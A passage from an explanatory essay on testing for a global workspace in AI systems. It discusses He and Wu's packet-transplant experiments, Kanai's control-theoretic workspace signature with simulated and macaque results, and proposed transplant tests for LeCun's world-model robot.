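The opposite mistake, overlooking a workspace that the system uses, is possible when there is a second route. In another pair of models, He and Wu added a direct connection between the two fact-storing modules and switched off the workspace in half the training examples. Setting the workspace to zero then reduced the number of correct answers by only 22 and 6 out of 512. But transplanting a packet through the workspace moved 76 and 134 outputs to the hybrid answer, whereas random noise of the same size moved 3 and 2. The models were therefore using the workspace, although they performed almost as well without it. LeCun's modules also have several routes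 to related information, so an engineer who only cut connections might miss some that the robot normally uses.

### Messages that are not broadcasts

He and Wu also trained models with no common broadcast, in which each receiver draws separately on the other modules' packets. A transplant gave the hybrid answer in 410 and 399 of 512 cases, up from 23 and 18. In the changed cases, the two query interventions also almost always worked. So point-to-point messages can pass both the content and query tests.

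A workspace without competition can also pass the tests. In four models, the researchers fixed the share of every packet, including the empty one, at one fifth. Transplanting one packet gave the hybrid answer in 1,835 of 2,048 cases, and transplanting the source's packets from three rounds gave it in 2,001, the same number as in the models with learned shares. These results are encouraging for using the tests on other kinds of system, but they also mean that passing shows only that a module uses a message, not that the message was broadcast.

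The cost formula in DINO-WM would pass the content test automatically, because it computes the distance to its goal from whatever state it receives. In a simplified example where states are single numbers, the planner predicts a final state of 3 when the goal is 5, so the cost is the squared distance, 4. In a second task it predicts 9 when the goal is 8, for a cost of 1. If we transplant the 9 into the first task, the formula combines it with that task's goal of 5 and gives 16, the hybrid answer. It would give 4 if it ignored the transplanted state and 1 if it relayed the second task's answer. One permanent connection to one reader is therefore enough to pass the test.

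### What goes in and what comes out

He and Wu follow particular messages to see what a receiver does with them. Kanai (2026), in *A Control-Theoretic Formulation of Global Workspace Theory*, instead measures how strongly a candidate workspace and the rest of a network influence each other. The measure uses two ideas from control engineering. Reachability is how strongly, and in which directions, activity elsewhere can change the candidate's internal state. Observability is how strongly differences in that state later show up in the rest of the network.

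In the simplest version, two equations describe the candidate:

w[t+1] = A w[t] + B u[t]

y[t] = C w[t]

The vector w is the candidate's internal state, u is the activity that reaches it from outside, and y is its effect on the outside. A describes how the internal state changes from one step to the next, B describes the connections into the candidate, and C describes the connections out of it. The reachability matrix contains B, AB, A²B and so on over a chosen number of steps, and the observability matrix contains C, CA, CA² and so on. Their product contains terms such as CB and CAB, which describe influence that enters the candidate, travels through it and leaves.

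The product CAB matters because a candidate can have strong inputs and outputs without passing information from one to the other. Suppose its state consists of two numbers. Other modules can change only the first, and only the second affects other modules. If nothing links the two numbers, the product is zero, however strong the outside connections are. If each step adds half of the first number to the second, and the outside connections have strength 1, CAB = 0.5, so an input of 1 comes out as 0.5 after one internal step.

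Kanai summarises the product with a signature of four parts:

- Capacity is the amount of influence that could get through if the directions in which the candidate receives matched those in which it sends as well as possible.
- Alignment is the fraction of that capacity that does get through.
- Effective dimension is the number of independent routes through the candidate, which Kanai divides by the candidate's size.
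- Breadth is how evenly the influence is spread over all the pairs of source and target modules.

Kanai multiplies the four to get a combined score and uses it to search for candidates of a given size. He does not intend the score as a measure of consciousness, and he leaves open which parts of the signature conscious access requires.

### A planted mediator

Kanai checked the measure on a simulated network of 64 nodes, 48 of them in four specialist modules. The other 16 formed four groups of four. One group, the planted mediator, could pass varied information between the modules. Another mainly sent information, a third mainly received it, and the fourth was a densely connected hub whose inputs and outputs were nearly identical. A decoy combined two sending nodes with two receiving ones.

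| Group of four nodes | Capacity | Alignment | Effective dimension | Breadth | Combined score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Planted mediator | 3.699 | 0.978 | 3.839 | 0.934 | 3.242 |
| Dense hub | 2.882 | 1.000 | 1.002 | 0.926 | 0.668 |
| Decoy | 2.775 | 0.145 | 2.961 | 0.825 | 0.245 |
| Receive-only nodes | 0.112 | 0.965 | 3.477 | 0.860 | 0.080 |
| Send-only nodes | 0.146 | 0.899 | 3.399 | 0.701 | 0.078 |

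The hub reached nearly as many pairs of modules as the mediator, but almost everything it carried went through a single route. The decoy had plenty of capacity but little alignment, because its receiving nodes were poorly connected to its sending nodes. A simpler measure that treated access in and access out separately ranked the decoy above the mediator, at 4.107 to 3.074. The combined score ranked the mediator first among all 635,376 possible groups of four. Kanai had designed the mediator to have the properties that the score rewards, so this result shows that the score works as intended in a simple network, not that brains or robots work this way.

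The hub is a useful comparison for LeCun's planner. In the cup example, the gradient responded only to the lean. An actor that learns about the predicted state only through that cost can detect changes in just one direction, however many numbers the state contains. The cost module is harder to classify because the result depends on where an engineer measures. The module receives the whole state, so its internal activity might show many independent effects, but its output is a single number.

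Kanai also simulated a network in which the connections stayed fixed while a context variable opened or closed the route between receiving and sending nodes. With the route closed, the candidate still had capacity, but little influence got through. When the route opened, alignment rose and the influence got through. In another simulation, the combined score at the same external input was 0.0019 if the route had previously been closed and 1.249 if it had been open. We therefore can't calculate the score from a wiring diagram alone. In LeCun's agent, the score should change between planning and Mode-1, where the policy module acts without the world model, even though the connections stay the same.

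### Anaesthetised macaques

Kanai tested whether the signature could be estimated from a real brain by applying it to recordings from electrodes on the surface of four macaques' brains. The recordings covered 11 days and included both wakefulness and deep anaesthesia. If the combined score tracked consciousness, it should have dropped under anaesthesia, but it roughly doubled for groups of four recording channels.

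Anaesthesia makes brain activity slow and highly predictable. A model fitted to the recordings explained a median of 25% of the variation in activity 25 milliseconds ahead when the animals were awake, and 89% under anaesthesia. Strong, regular activity raised the amount of influence getting through to 2.13 times its waking level, while alignment fell to 0.91 of its waking level. Breadth changed little for groups of four. For groups of five it fell to 0.83 of its waking level, but the uncertainty range (0.69 to 1.06) includes no change.

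The rise in strength and the fall in alignment are the clearest results, and they support keeping the parts of the signature separate. Kanai describes the analysis as preliminary, not as a test of workspace theory. It uses data from four animals, and the model estimates which activity predicts which but doesn't establish the actual connections. Such an analysis would be easier on a robot because the world model's parameters are known. An engineer could calculate how a small change in any input affects each module, though the result would hold only for the situation in which it was calculated.

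### How broad is a world model?

Breadth is the part of the signature closest to the question of reach. To calculate it, Kanai divides the rest of the network into m modules, which gives m² pairs of a source and a target, including pairs in which a module gets back its own influence. The energy of a pair is the squared strength of the influence that travels from the source through the candidate to the target. If f is the fraction of the total energy on a pair, then:

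H = −Σ f ln f

Breadth = exp(H) / m²

H is the entropy, which is larger when the energy is spread more evenly. If n pairs carry equal energy and the others carry none, exp(H) = n and breadth is n/m².

Kanai does not apply this to a world model, so the figures below are an illustration, not a published result. The world model is the candidate, and the four modules around it are perception, cost, actor and memory, which form 16 possible source-target pairs. Perception, the actor and memory supply information, while the cost module and memory receive predictions, assuming that memory stores them. These three sources and two targets make six open pairs, each carrying equal energy.

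| Arrangement | Sources | Targets | Open pairs | Breadth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Planning loop as described | Perception, actor, memory | Cost, memory | 6 | 0.375 |
| Actor also reads predictions | Perception, actor, memory | Cost, memory, actor | 9 | 0.5625 |
| Cost also supplies content | All four | Cost, memory, actor | 12 | 0.75 |
| Perception also reads predictions | All four | All four | 16 | 1 |

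The last step gives perception a return path, including the pair that runs from perception through the world model and back. Breadth then reaches its maximum, although all the connections are permanent and no prediction has had to compete. Kanai acknowledges that the formulation leaves out how contents compete and why access to the workspace is serial. A full breadth score would therefore reflect reach and return, but not selection.

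The assumption of equal energy also hides how much breadth depends on the way energy is divided among the pairs. Suppose one of the six pairs in the first arrangement carries 95% of the energy and the other five carry 1% each. Breadth falls from 0.375 to about 0.08, though the wiring is the same. Six equally faint connections would still score 0.375, even if none was strong enough to affect what a module did, because the formula uses only each pair's share of the total. Real figures would have to come from a trained robot. A gradient that only corrects the actor's plan shouldn't count as content from the cost module.

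Dividing the modules differently also changes the answer. If we add the configurator as a fifth module that supplies settings but receives no predictions, eight of the 25 pairs are open, and breadth falls to 0.32. If we instead split the cost module into 20 separate terms, there are three sources, 21 targets and 23 modules, so breadth is 63/529, or about 0.12. When we counted only readers, the same split raised the share of modules that read the prediction from a third to 84%. Breadth falls because the 20 cost terms supply nothing to the world model. Kanai recommends fixing the division in advance and trying a few plausible alternatives, which would at least show whether a conclusion depends on the division.

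### A transplant for the robot

A three-answer transplant could test whether the robot's speech module uses a prediction. This proposal is based on the method of He and Wu, who did not test a robot or a world model. Suppose the speech module recognises voices and keeps its own record of who is sitting where. In the first scene, Nina is on the left, Omar is on the right, and the robot's adopted plan will spill coffee to the left. In the second scene, coffee will spill to the right, where Priya is sitting.

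The engineer runs the robot in the first scene and replaces the predicted state sent to the speech module with the one from the second. The module's record of voices stays as it was. It can then warn one of three people:

| Person warned | What the speech module did | What the result would show |
|---|---|---|
| Nina | Ignored the transplanted prediction | The connection made no difference to this warning |
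| Priya | Gave the second scene's answer | The transplanted state supplied the whole answer |
| Omar | Combined "right" with its own record | The module used the prediction together with its own knowledge |

The world model's input must include who was sitting where, since otherwise a relay could not produce Priya's name. Even then, Priya's name would be harder to interpret than "kitchen" was in the language model. A predicted state describes a whole scene, so the speech module might identify both the spill and Priya in it and compute the warning without using any knowledge of its own. Omar's name is clearer evidence, because it can't come from the transplanted state.

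The speech module might produce Nina's name even if it can sometimes use the prediction, because it received information about the original spill by another route or failed to decode this particular state. To check, the engineer could repeat the test with other spills and remove any camera that gives the speech module a separate view. Replacing a state with an identical copy should change nothing, and replacing it with random noise of the same size should rarely produce Omar's name.

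Changing only the part of the state that represents the spill would help to identify what the warning depended on. *Probing the "Conscious" Mind* describes an intervention of this type. A model sees a Canadian flag and has to name the country's capital. The researchers replace the part of its internal state that represents Canada with the corresponding part from an Australian flag, and leave the rest alone. If the answer changes from "Ottawa" to "Canberra", later computation must have used that part of the state. For the robot, the formula would be:

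s′ = (I − P) s₁ + P s₂

Here s₁ and s₂ are the predicted states from the two scenes, and P picks out the directions that represent which way the coffee will spill. I is the identity, so I − P keeps everything in s₁ except those directions. If the speech module still warned Omar, changing the direction of the spill would be enough to redirect the warning. This version can't show whether the module relies on its own record of where people are or on the world model's, since both now place Omar on the right, so the engineer should use it alongside the full transplant.

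Even if Omar were warned in every trial, the warnings could come through a dedicated connection from the world model to the speech module. To look for a broadcast, the engineer would have to send the same prediction to modules that do different work. For instance, perception could receive the donor's prediction of a spill to the right while its camera showed the first scene. If it then extracted finer detail from the right side of the current image, it would have combined the prediction with information available only to perception. LeCun describes no connection in his design that would allow this.

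The source should vary too, so that information about the lid, for example, must pass through the same channel that just carried the prediction of a spill. The added-module test from the speech example would also show whether a new module could join without its own connection to every source.

Testing whether contents compete requires a separate measurement, and even He and Wu's model provides only part of one. In an earlier set of four models with the same design, they reduced the source's share of the mixture to 1% while transplanting its packet, and only 1–3% of the transplant's effect remained. At a share of 30%, about half remained. A packet's influence therefore depends on its share of the mixture. But the source had the largest share in every case they checked at that round, and the shares barely changed from one question to another, so the supposed competition worked much like a fixed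 schedule.

The engineer could repeat the earlier test of adding a cat to the robot's scene, this time recording what every reader does. If the cat displaced the cup from a small shared workspace, all the readers should lose access to the spill at the same time.
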